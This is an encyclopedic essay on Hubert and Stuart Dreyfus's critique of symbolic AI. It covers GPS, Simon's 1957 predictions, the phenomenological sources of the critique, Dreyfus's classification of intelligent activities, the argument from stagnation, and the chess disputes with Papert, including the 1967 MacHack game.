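# The Dreyfus critique of symbolic AI and its claim that human-level machine intelligence was out of reach

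## Symbolic AI, phenomenology and the Dreyfus brothers

The Dreyfus critique is a set of arguments against symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), the field's first main approach. Symbolic AI tries to build intelligence from explicit symbols that stand for things and explicit rules for manipulating them. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began the critique in the early 1960s, and his younger brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, later joined him. They argued that symbolic AI could not reach human-level intelligence, meaning the ability to do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. In their view, human intelligence rests on bodily skill and on a grasp of situations that nobody can write down as rules.

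AI got its name and research programme from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. From then until the early 1980s, most researchers shared the symbolic approach, so an attack on it was in effect an attack on AI as people then practised it.

### How a symbolic program works

In symbolic AI, a symbol is a mark that stands for something by convention. *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), a survey of the philosopher's work, gives the example of the word "dog", which does not look like a dog and has no built-in connection with one. A computer handles such a mark by its form alone and does not have to know what a dog is. A rule might replace every occurrence of one string of marks with another string. A second rule then applies to the new string and produces a third, and so on. The procedure is useful because a programmer has arranged the marks and rules so that a person can read the final string as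 a true statement or a workable plan.

The hard part is choosing which rule to apply next. In most interesting problems, the possible sequences of steps multiply so fast that no computer can try them all. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, dealt with this by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that cut down a search without guaranteeing the best answer. They had studied how students solve logic problems and noticed shortcuts that often helped and sometimes failed, such as always trying to replace a longer expression with a shorter one. With J. C. Shaw of RAND, they built such shortcuts into the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. In 1957 they tried to separate the general part of the method from the logic, so that one program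 could work on many kinds of problem. They called this program the General Problem Solver, or GPS.

GPS worked by means-ends reasoning. It compared its current state with its goal and looked for something that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon explained this with a domestic example, which Dreyfus (1972) quotes at length in *What Computers Can't Do*. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the desired one is distance, and his car can change distance, but it won't run. Getting the car working becomes a new goal, and for that he needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one. The next difference is therefore one of communication, which a telephone can remove. He can pick up the telephone straight away, so he needs no further goals. He then meets the existing goals in reverse order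 by calling the shop, having the battery fitted, starting the car and taking his son to school.

The method makes three assumptions. First, the program can detect how an object differs from the desired one. Second, each action (an "operator") changes some features and leaves others alone, so the program can pick an action by the change it produces. Third, some differences are harder to remove than others, so it is worth removing a hard one even if doing so creates several easier ones. The father does this when he exchanges a problem of distance for a problem of batteries, and then exchanges that for a telephone call.

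To run the method on a computer, someone has to supply, in symbols, a way of describing each state, a list of the differences that can occur, and the actions that affect each difference. The nursery-school story illustrated the idea but was not one of the program's tasks. GPS solved problems such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals ever eating the missionaries. A few symbols are enough to describe any position in that puzzle, since all that matters is how many people of each kind are on each bank and where the boat is.

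### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in October 1975. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), reduced the general idea behind such programs to one sentence, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It states that a machine they called a physical symbol system, and only such a machine, "has the necessary and sufficient means" for acting with general intelligence.

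Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing physical patterns, called symbols, that combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, alter, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the machine can use it to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also stand for one of the machine's own processes, which the machine can then carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this definition.

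"Sufficient" means that a big enough physical symbol system, organised in the right way, can show general intelligence, by which Newell and Simon meant intelligence of the same scope as human action. This is a claim about what engineers can build. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, which is a claim about people as well as machines. One could accept either claim and reject the other. Newell and Simon presented the two together as an empirical hypothesis that might be false, and compared its role to that of the doctrine in biology that all living things consist of cells. Hubert does not answer the hypothesis directly in his early writings, because his first long paper on AI appeared ten years before it was stated in this form. He attacks the same assumptions, which he found in the research of the 1950s and 1960s.

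### Simon's predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to running organisations, and his listeners were used to problems they could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Simon told them that computers would soon take on "ill-structured" problems, the kind managers settle by judgment. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed the address and described its content as joint work, although most later writers, including Hubert, credit the forecasts to Simon alone.

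There were four of them, each to come true within ten years:

1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out of the competition.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

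Simon also claimed more broadly that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as people had worked on. This last claim amounts to a forecast of human-level intelligence, but he gave no date for it.

Simon's evidence was thin, and he warned his audience that successful programs of this type were still very few. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints long extracts from the talk, including most of his examples. One program could learn to tell a letter O from a letter A, and another found proofs of theorems. One computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played fair checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music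 in what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina.

Hubert judged the whole field by these forecasts. Dreyfus (1965) listed all four near the beginning of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and said he hoped AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with what had happened. In his 1972 book, he observed that none of the field's meetings had marked the anniversary; the list in that book omits the music forecast. Simon had not become more cautious. In 1965, according to Brey, he forecast that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task a human could, and two years later Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected the field to reach all its important goals within a generation.

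### Three ideas from philosophy

The brothers saw symbolic AI as the newest form of an old project. Thomas Hobbes had written in the seventeenth century that reason "is nothing but reckoning", and Leibniz later hoped for an exact language in which people could settle any dispute by calculating. Both wanted what the brothers call formalization, which means restating an activity as exact rules applied to separate, unambiguous items. A digital computer needs its instructions in that form, so it seemed to be the device that could finally carry out the project.

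Hubert drew his objections to this tradition from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes how things show up in lived experience, before any theory about them. This was an unusual source for a critique of computer programs, since phenomenologists had written little about particular machines and few engineers read them. He took his main ideas from the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He also used the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was not a phenomenologist but had come to related conclusions about language.

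Heidegger, a German philosopher, argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people encounter things as equipment, already connected with other equipment and with what somebody is trying to do, rather than as bare objects to which they then attach uses. His example was the direction signal on a car, which means something only where there are roads, other vehicles and traffic rules. A driver behind who sees it gives way or stops, usually without thinking about the signal as an object. For Heidegger, being in a situation means being familiar with such a network of uses before reasoning about any part of it.

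Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher whose *Phenomenology of Perception* came out in 1945, made the body central to his account of perception. A learner driver or dancer follows instructions slowly and clumsily until the body takes over and the movements become smooth and adaptable. His most often repeated example is a blind man with a cane. When the man runs his hand along the cane, he notices its weight and smoothness, but when he walks with it, he stops attending to the pressure in his palm and feels the kerb at the far end. Bodily skills like this also carry over from one part of the body to another, so a person who knows what roughness feels like can recognise it with a hand or a foot.

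Wittgenstein changed his mind about language, and the brothers used only his later work, above all the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He pointed out there that a rule does not determine how it is to be applied. A walker follows a signpost in the direction the arrow points, but nothing in the sign itself rules out reading the arrow from tip to tail. One could add a second rule for reading arrows, but that rule would need interpreting too, and the series has to end somewhere. According to Wittgenstein, it ends in practice, where people who have grown up with signposts simply go the right way.

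Several of the brothers' terms come from these ideas. Know-how is practical skill, as opposed to knowledge that can be stated as facts. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The background is the unstated skills, habits and shared practices that words and facts depend on to make sense, such as everything a driver takes for granted on seeing a signal flash.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus (1992) described everything he had written on AI since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that the symbolic programme would fail. He had got that intuition from reading these three philosophers. He had also conceded in the 1972 book that the alternative picture of human behaviour he drew from them was vaguer and less experimental than the theories he wanted to replace.

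### The brothers and the RAND paper

Hubert taught philosophy at MIT from 1960 to 1968 and spent most of his later career at the University of California, Berkeley. Brey reports that students in his MIT classes on theories of knowledge and perception told him the computer had made such theories obsolete, and that Minsky's group, a short walk away, was going to build a machine that could know and perceive by itself. Hubert's first published reply was a half-page objection to a talk Simon gave in 1961.

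He also discussed the matter with Stuart, who had programmed the JOHNNIAC, an early computer at RAND. While there, Stuart had written a book with the mathematician Richard Bellman on dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions. In 1962 he simplified a piece of mathematics that researchers later used to train neural networks, which are programs of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training rather than by hand. He received a doctorate in applied mathematics from Harvard in 1964 and later became a professor of industrial engineering and operations research at Berkeley.

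RAND hired Hubert, through Stuart, as a consultant to assess the AI work Newell and Simon had been doing there. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964 and turned it into a paper that likened the field to alchemy. Newell and Simon objected strongly. Paul Armer, who had hired him at RAND, had wanted an impartial assessor and had not known about Hubert's earlier attack on Simon. Armer delayed the paper, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason not to publish it. It came out in December 1965 with a first-page note saying that the views were the author's own and that RAND reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff. The note did little to placate Simon, who resented seeing RAND's name on the paper.

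Stuart's part in the critique grew with time. The 1965 paper only thanks him, along with three other people, for encouragement and suggestions. By the time of the second edition of his book, in 1979, Hubert had come to believe that common sense consists largely of know-how, but by his own account he could not show why a programmer might not write that know-how down as facts and rules after all. Dreyfus credits Stuart with filling the gap, through a description of the stages people pass through as they acquire a skill. From 1980 on, much of the brothers' writing about AI appeared under both names. The main works are these:

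- 1965: *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert's paper for RAND.
- 1972: *What Computers Can't Do*, his book-length treatment, which reviews AI research from 1957 to 1967 and then the assumptions behind it.
- 1979: a revised edition of the book. Its new introduction argues that common sense is a kind of know-how, and so not a store of facts that programmers have yet to enter.
- 1980: *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report by both brothers for the United States Air Force.
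- 1986: *Mind over Machine*, by both, which sets the account of skill against expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists.
- 1988: "Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain", an essay by both in the journal *Daedalus*, on symbolic AI and its rival, the neural network.
- 1992: *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a third edition of Hubert's book under a new title. By then he regarded symbolic AI as a failed research programme, and he told readers in the introduction that the book now offered "a view of a bygone period of history".

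## What exactly was said to be impossible

Hubert Dreyfus has a reputation for having said that artificial intelligence was impossible. That could mean at least four things:

1. Digital computers do not think the way people do.
2. Programs that work by explicit rules would soon stop improving much.
3. Nobody could program adult human intelligence by writing down facts and rules, even in principle.
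4. No machine of any kind could be intelligent.

Dreyfus held the first three claims and denied the fourth. The claims also depend on different evidence. A computer that wins at chess by a method no person uses does not refute the first. Continued progress by rule-based programs would refute the second. Refuting the third would require building a program with the general intelligence of an adult out of explicit facts and rules.

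### The three claims he made

In the 1965 memo, Dreyfus supported the first claim with Newell and Simon's own records. They had asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the steps GPS took on the same problems. In one case, the person and the program picked the same rule for changing a sign. GPS applied it to the expression it had reached, but the person went back and corrected an earlier use of the rule. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this, and suggested giving the program a little hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus thought the person was doing something other than searching, since a program that rechecked all its past steps at every stage would soon have far too much to do.

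Dreyfus did not conclude from such differences that computers would fail. They might still get the same results in their own way, and he treated that as a separate question.

His second claim was a judgment about the field's record. "The boundary may be near", he wrote in the memo, adding that only experiments could show how much further researchers would get with faster machines, better programming languages and cleverer heuristics. He was more confident in the 1972 book, where he called further significant progress "extremely unlikely" and said that anyone who still expected it now had to show why.

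The third claim, the philosophical one, is that researchers could not produce a finished adult intelligence by supplying it with facts and rules. In the book, Dreyfus compared this aim to the birth of Athena, who sprang full-grown from the head of Zeus. He thought it could not work because somebody has to know when a rule applies, and writing that knowledge down as more rules only postpones the difficulty.

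This claim was narrower than it sounds. Hubert accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain, by solving the equations that describe its physics and chemistry. He dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew the equations for the brain, and solving the equations for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. His in-principle objection was therefore to one way of programming a computer. He often wrote, however, as if the digital computer itself were at fault, which matters for neural networks because they run on digital computers today. He also hedged the claim oddly near the end of the book, where he called the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques", a much weaker claim than that it is unprogrammable in principle.

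### The claim he denied

Hubert Dreyfus explicitly denied the fourth claim. In the introduction to his 1972 book, he wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, "would be intelligent". Later in the book he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, provided they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. He set that possibility aside because he found only the digital version of the question philosophically interesting. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on machine translation, noted in the book's preface that Dreyfus did not place the mind outside the physical universe or beyond the reach of science.

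The 1965 memo suggests the same conclusion less directly. Dreyfus wrote in its summary that significant progress on the hardest kinds of task would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He recommended cooperation between people and digital computers in the short run and "non-digital automata" in the long run. A digital computer represents everything by separate states, such as a switch being on or off, while an analogue device works with continuous quantities, as a slide rule does with lengths. Dreyfus believed the evidence showed that the brain was more like an analogue device. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer that dealt naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

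By 1972 Dreyfus was also considering a computer that learns as a child does. Babies seem to respond from birth to certain features of their surroundings, such as nipples and smiles. Programming a few such reflexes and letting the computer learn, he wrote, "might be a way out" of the problem of recognising contexts. But the only attempt he knew of was a student project at MIT that modelled how an infant learns to suck its thumb. He also thought it unclear how a learner would get from fixed responses to an adult's flexible ones unless it already had the grasp of situations that the method was supposed to produce. He concluded that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of the time. In a note he added that nobody had ruled out learning by a sufficiently complex neural network. He was doubtful about all this, but he did not say it was impossible.

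Readers have often missed these distinctions. In 1965 Hubert wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock*, took him to mean that none ever would. Hubert protested in 1972 that he had only reported what programs could do at the time.

### Four kinds of activity

In both texts, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on meaning and context. This classification is his most precise statement of what he thought programmers could and could not do. The table uses the 1972 numbering and most of his examples.

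| | I. Associationistic | II. Simple formal | III. Complex formal | IV. Non-formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and situation | Irrelevant | Meanings fully explicit; situation makes no difference | As in II in principle; in practice the parts depend on one another | Essential, and not explicit |
| How people learn it | Innately or by repetition | By rule | By rule and practice | From clear examples |
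| Games | "Geography" | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Chess, go | Riddles |
| Problems | Mazes, by trial and error | Simple combinatorial puzzles | Complex combinatorial problems that need planning | Open-ended problems that need insight |
| Language and proof | Word-by-word translation | Theorems that a mechanical procedure can prove | Theorems with no such procedure | Translation that depends on context |
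| Patterns | Rigid patterns that trigger a response | Typed letters, by a list of traits | Complex patterns hidden in noise | Varied and distorted patterns |
| Kind of program | Decision tree, list search, template | Algorithm | Search-pruning heuristics | None |

Associationistic activities need only a link between one item and the next. In the game of Geography, a player names a country that begins with the last letter of the country just named, so a program needs only a list of countries to play.

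Simple formal activities have exact rules and few enough possibilities for a computer to work through, so an algorithm, a procedure guaranteed to reach the answer, is enough. Hubert Dreyfus thought heuristics were a handicap here, and he compared two programs as evidence. The Logic Theorist, which used heuristics, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A program by the logician Hao Wang used no heuristics and proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

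Chess is in the third column because its rules are as exact as those of tic-tac-toe but it has far too many possible games to work through. A programmer therefore has to cut the search down, and tends to borrow methods from human players, such as judging how strong a position looks. Hubert objected that people rely on abilities from the fourth column when they make such judgments. He did not say that chess was beyond computers in principle. He wrote that how far heuristics could get before they ran into trouble was "an empirical question".

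Hubert Dreyfus enters "None" for non-formal activity, the everyday kind that depends on unstated meaning and context. Someone who reads a sentence with an ambiguous word usually settles on the right sense without noticing the other. People do this in an orderly way, but in his view not by following rules, so a programmer has no rules to copy. Dreyfus offered these activities as an answer to Paul Armer, who had asked for clearly defined tasks that only people could then do but that machines might one day manage. He replied in 1965 that such machines could not be digital computers.

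The memo lists the same four kinds of activity in a different order, with non-formal second, simple formal third and complex formal fourth. So "Area II" in 1965 means the activities he thought nobody could program, while in 1972 it means those where AI had "its only unqualified successes". He worried that the later order was misleading too, because it makes non-formal activity look like one more step up in complexity. He considered it more primitive than the formal kinds, since people have natural language before mathematics. The memo classes checkers as a simple formal game, but the book uses it as an example of how heuristics can work up to a point in complex formal games.

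Hubert Dreyfus used the table to explain why researchers had been too hopeful. Newell, Shaw and Simon had introduced the Logic Theorist as a way to learn how to solve difficult problems, such as proving theorems, discovering scientific laws, playing chess and understanding English prose. In his classification, these problems range from the second column to the fourth, and success in the second was no reason to expect success in the fourth.

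Dreyfus still expected progress on simple formal tasks, and thought a machine might replace people in jobs such as exploring planets. For the third and fourth columns, he recommended that people and machines divide the work. In 1972 he cited the program SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics), which had settled an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. A mathematician watched it derive formulas, deleted the unimportant ones, and added axioms when it could make no more useful progress.

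### The argument from stagnation

Dreyfus based the second claim, that progress was about to stall, on a pattern he had found in four areas of research by 1965. Each began with quick success on simple tasks or poor results on harder ones. Researchers then predicted much more, and progress slowed.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program played fairly well by 1955, and an improved version beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs had done worse. A group at Los Alamos had written one that could beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, Hubert Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board.

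Work on problem solving had started with the Logic Theorist and GPS, but in December 1962 Newell admitted that most of the difficulties in organising such programs remained wholly or partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter's program proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did so in that time. A reviewer had praised the geometry program for finding a proof that, the reviewer claimed, the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. The proof showed that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Hubert Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300.

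Dreyfus wrote that translation had "the most unequivocal failure". Oettinger had built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on research. The dictionary could replace words one by one, but nobody had found a way to choose the right word by context, or to settle on a single grammatical structure for a sentence that human readers find unambiguous. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked in the field, said researchers were optimistic early on because they had quickly solved a great many problems, but these were the easy ones.

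The fourth area, pattern recognition, had produced programs that read hand-sent Morse code and others that learned to recognise hand-printed letters. Most depended on a person to tell them which features to look for, though Hubert mentioned an exception, a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and tested its own features. In 1957 one specialist had promised that within about two years there would be a device that could read a whole page at a glance. By 1963 Oettinger foresaw machines that could read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

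Researchers expected to overcome the difficulties because they assumed that people face the same ones and overcome them by step-by-step processing like a computer's. On that view, the steps must exist, and someone would eventually find them. Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody had given good evidence for this assumption. Without it, he thought, the slowdown was a reason to suspect a limit.

### Alchemy and the climb to the moon

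Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Hubert Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. His actual example was a program that answered questions about baseball in a very restricted vocabulary. The same collection presented the program as an important initial step towards discovering how people understand language. The mistake is to treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal without any reason to think the path leads there. The index of his 1972 book lists this mistake as the "first-step fallacy", and he was still writing about it in 2012.

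Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were making the same mistake as the alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, after several hundred years of failing to turn lead into gold, still refused to believe that chemical methods could not do it. Feigenbaum and Feldman had written that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or proof of an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrote their passage as an equally plausible fifteenth-century case for alchemy, with metals in place of programs and the philosopher's stone as the goal.

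People eventually reached the goal in both comparisons. Physicists made gold from lead by changing the nucleus of the atom, and astronauts had landed on the moon by 1972. Both comparisons describe people taking the wrong route to something possible, which fits Hubert's rejection of the claim that no machine could be intelligent.

Slow progress and missed forecasts are weak evidence of a barrier, though. We know that no tree reaches the moon because we know how far away the moon is, but nobody in 1965 knew how far GPS was from human intelligence. Slow progress also has an ordinary explanation, which Oettinger gave in his preface to the book: very large difficulties may normally take a long time to overcome. Hubert stressed that he was measuring the field against its own expectations, not those of impatient outsiders. That makes it fair to blame the forecasters for the missed forecasts, but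 it doesn't show whether the task has a limit.

Two of the four areas later overcame their stalls, but in different ways. Chess programs improved on the old method, largely by searching more positions on faster machines, and eventually beat every human player. Translation became useful only after researchers adopted a new method, replacing hand-written rules with programs trained on large collections of translated text. Yet the two stalls had looked much alike in 1965. Hubert's table, which puts chess and translation in different columns, was a better guide to this difference than his argument from stagnation.

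Dreyfus seems to have known that the record was not enough. He opened the last part of the memo by conceding that nobody had yet given an argument against continuing progress. He wrote that showing the difficulties were more than temporary would require finding limits on machines that do not apply to people. The case for a permanent barrier therefore depends on the third claim.

### How the 1965 memo did as a prediction

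In *AI prediction case study 2*, part of a paper for a 2012 conference, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the memo as a forecast. They classed Hubert Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, but they were impressed and judged that he was often right for the right reasons. He had expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and it did. He had also seen that ambiguity in language would give computers great trouble, that context matters, and that people recognise objects by unconscious processes.

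They thought his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes. They cited his remark about the boundary and his advice that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards intelligent machines until they had non-digital machines. By the time of their paper, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages at least understandably and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay. He had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he described.

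Hubert later said that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues discount this as a later reinterpretation, because the memo strongly suggests that progress had a limit. Their reading is fair for digital computers. But the memo does not support the broader charge that he thought no machine could be intelligent, since he already called for non-digital automata in it.

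They also asked whether anyone could have known in 1965 that Dreyfus deserved a hearing. He was an outsider contradicting the experts, mostly on the strength of his own judgment, and such people are usually wrong. They suggested that computer scientists of the time could at least have allowed that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and stalling continued.

One reader of the post agreed that Hubert had been mostly right in 1965 but thought forecasters had nothing to learn from him. If three-quarters of the items in a set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right three-quarters of the time without having learned anything, and a critic who always answers "never" is like that program. The objection works against a blanket forecast of failure, but the table gives different forecasts for different kinds of task. Hubert expected success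 with associationistic and simple formal tasks, limited success with complex formal ones and failure only with non-formal ones, so later results could show him right in one column and wrong in another. He did worst in the third and fourth columns, since heuristic search succeeded at chess and programs that learn from data now do much of what he had marked "None".

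## Chess and the ability to notice what matters

Hubert Dreyfus compared a person with a program in most detail in the chess pages of the 1965 memo. He made three claims there that should be judged separately: that good players find promising moves by noticing them, that programs without this ability would play badly, and that nobody could give the ability to a digital computer.

### Why a program cannot try everything

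A chess player usually has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each. Looking n single moves ahead therefore means considering about 30ⁿ sequences. In checkers, a player usually has about 7 moves. Both figures come from Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a hostile reply to Dreyfus's memo. Papert was a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT.

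| Single moves ahead | Sequences in checkers | Sequences in chess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 590 trillion |
| 20 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |

Chess is commonly estimated to have 10¹²⁰ possible complete games, so a program has to ignore most of them. Dreyfus thought that every known heuristic either discarded some good moves or left too many moves to consider. Newell had once suggested that a program should look for queen sacrifices now and then, at random. Dreyfus replied that it should look for them when a sacrifice is relevant. He came to see this as a small case of the relevance problem, the general difficulty of picking out what matters in a situation without first checking everything that might matter.

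Dreyfus was careless with numbers himself. In the memo he wrote that a checkers program could explore "all possibilities" to a depth of up to twenty moves. Papert pointed out that even with only five options per move, this gives more sequences than there are microseconds in a year. He complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation included no number between "twenty" and "enormous", and this was the most damaging of Papert's criticisms. In 1972 Dreyfus changed "all possibilities" to "all plausible moves".

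### Zeroing in and counting out

Simon had published a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", meaning a rook. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the opposing bishop retreats, he can check with his queen and capture the rook.

Dreyfus called the first part of this zeroing in, in which the player's attention goes to something worth examining before he has examined any moves there. What he notices can be vaguer than a rook, as when he feels that the opponent looks weak on one side of the board. Dreyfus called the second part counting out, which means going through moves and replies one by one, as a chess program does.

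Simon thought that masters prune their search with heuristics, which researchers could discover by studying what masters say and where they look. Dreyfus thought the transcript counted against this. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions when analysing a move. Dreyfus argued that if the player had found the rook by checking each enemy piece and its possible defenders, he would have had too few positions left to work out how to win it.

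This step is weak. The estimate of 100 refers to positions a player considers while analysing a move, but anyone can see whether a rook is defended by looking at the current position, where the opponent has at most sixteen pieces. Papert noted that a program has to look at every piece in turn anyway, if only to decide which legal moves are plausible.

Dreyfus had a better argument against the idea that the player had searched without being aware of it. If the unconscious search is fast and accurate, it is odd that it stops at the rook instead of going on to the best move, leaving the player to work out the rest slowly and awkwardly. If the search is poor, the player gains nothing by switching to a conscious version of the same process. No one had explained how a program's counting would turn into the experience of one part of the board standing out, either.

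Dreyfus's own explanation was fringe consciousness, an idea he took from the psychologist William James. It is a marginal awareness that guides attention without becoming its object. A simple example is the ticking of a clock that people notice only when it stops. Dreyfus thought a familiar house was closer to the chess case. The front looks thicker than a façade to someone who knows the house, because a marginal awareness of the rooms behind it affects how it looks. In the same way, awareness of the other pieces makes the area around the rook look promising, without the player going through them one by one.

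The argument about unconscious search does not account for the possibility that the unconscious process is quick and rough, good enough to choose where to look but not to settle on a move. It would then make sense to check its results slowly. Programmers can divide the work the same way. Papert observed that chess programs already had a "plausible move generator", which picked the moves worth searching. He likened it to zeroing in, but warned against taking the analogy too literally.

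The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the 1972 book for The New York Review of Books, found the idea of zeroing in ambiguous. It could mean arranging the data of a problem in a way that leads to a solution. That is already most of solving a problem, so claiming that machines cannot do it only amounts to claiming that they cannot solve the problem. It could also mean an experience in which the board seems to organise itself. A machine might never have that experience, but Dreyfus had not shown that it would need to.

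Dreyfus's account of how people play chess has held up well. The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters could do this perfectly, and weaker players did much worse. In 1973 William Chase and Simon repeated the test with pieces placed at random, and the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters evidently rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces rather than on better memories in general. Simon came to think that they know tens of thousands of these patterns, many of which bring a suitable move to mind. He and Dreyfus therefore largely agreed that masters see good moves before calculating, but they disagreed about whether a program could do the same. Simon thought it could, by storing patterns and matching them.

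### Can a program define danger?

Dreyfus also argued that a chess program could not define danger precisely without the definition becoming circular. The program needs to know when a piece is in danger in order to judge positions. But a piece under attack may be safe, because another piece defends it or because capturing it would allow a forced mate. Each improvement to the definition takes in more of the board, until it depends on things, such as a forced mate, that themselves depend on which pieces are in danger. The programmer can avoid this loop only by making the definitions cruder. According to Dreyfus, a person avoids it by making the idea of danger only as precise as the decision requires, an ability he called ambiguity tolerance.

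Dreyfus concluded that at this point the limits of a heuristic chess program would become "a matter of principle". This seems to conflict with another passage in the memo, where he calls his objection to chess programs "only a practical objection" because a computer could in principle calculate the whole game.

Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This definition works because each step uses a smaller number and the last one has a fixed answer. Chess programs can handle danger similarly. They follow captures and replies until the position is quiet or they reach a set depth, and then add up the pieces. This sometimes gives the wrong answer, but people misjudge danger too. Papert used the term "superhuman human fallacy" for counting an error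 against machines when people also make it.

### The ten-year-old and the MacHack match

In October 1960 a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus told the story more than once, and *The New Yorker* repeated it. Papert objected that the program still had bugs, and that the early chess programs had played too few games for anyone to find such faults. One loss by an unfinished program is poor evidence about chess programs in general.

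Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, soon wrote a much stronger program, usually called MacHack. He thought he could improve on an earlier program by MIT students and, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, added fifty heuristics drawn from his own knowledge of the game. In its first tournament, in January 1967, MacHack scored half a point from five games. A report reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017) gave it a provisional rating of 1239 and called its play "extremely erratic". (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 per cent.) According to *MacHack Attack*, that spring it became the first program to beat a person in a rated event, against an opponent rated 1510. It later reached 1400, the level of a good high-school player. ChessBase gives its best results as a draw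 with a player rated 1880 and a win against one rated 1720.

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack in 1967. Dreyfus played white and lost in 37 moves, according to the game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. At one point he threatened to win the program's queen, but MacHack gave check repeatedly until it could force an exchange of queens, and later mated his king in the middle of the board. Beating Dreyfus was not a great achievement. He called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls even that too generous and describes him as "simply a beginner".

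The computing newsletter *SIGART* printed the game with a single comment, the memo's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus replied, as he later did to Toffler, that this was not a prediction. Papert responded in a chapter section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", which included a digression headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". He argued that Dreyfus had used the weakness of existing programs as evidence that the boundary was near. If MacHack was a significant advance, Papert argued, that kind of evidence had misled Dreyfus. If it was not, then a "near" boundary could still be beyond the level most human players ever reach, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

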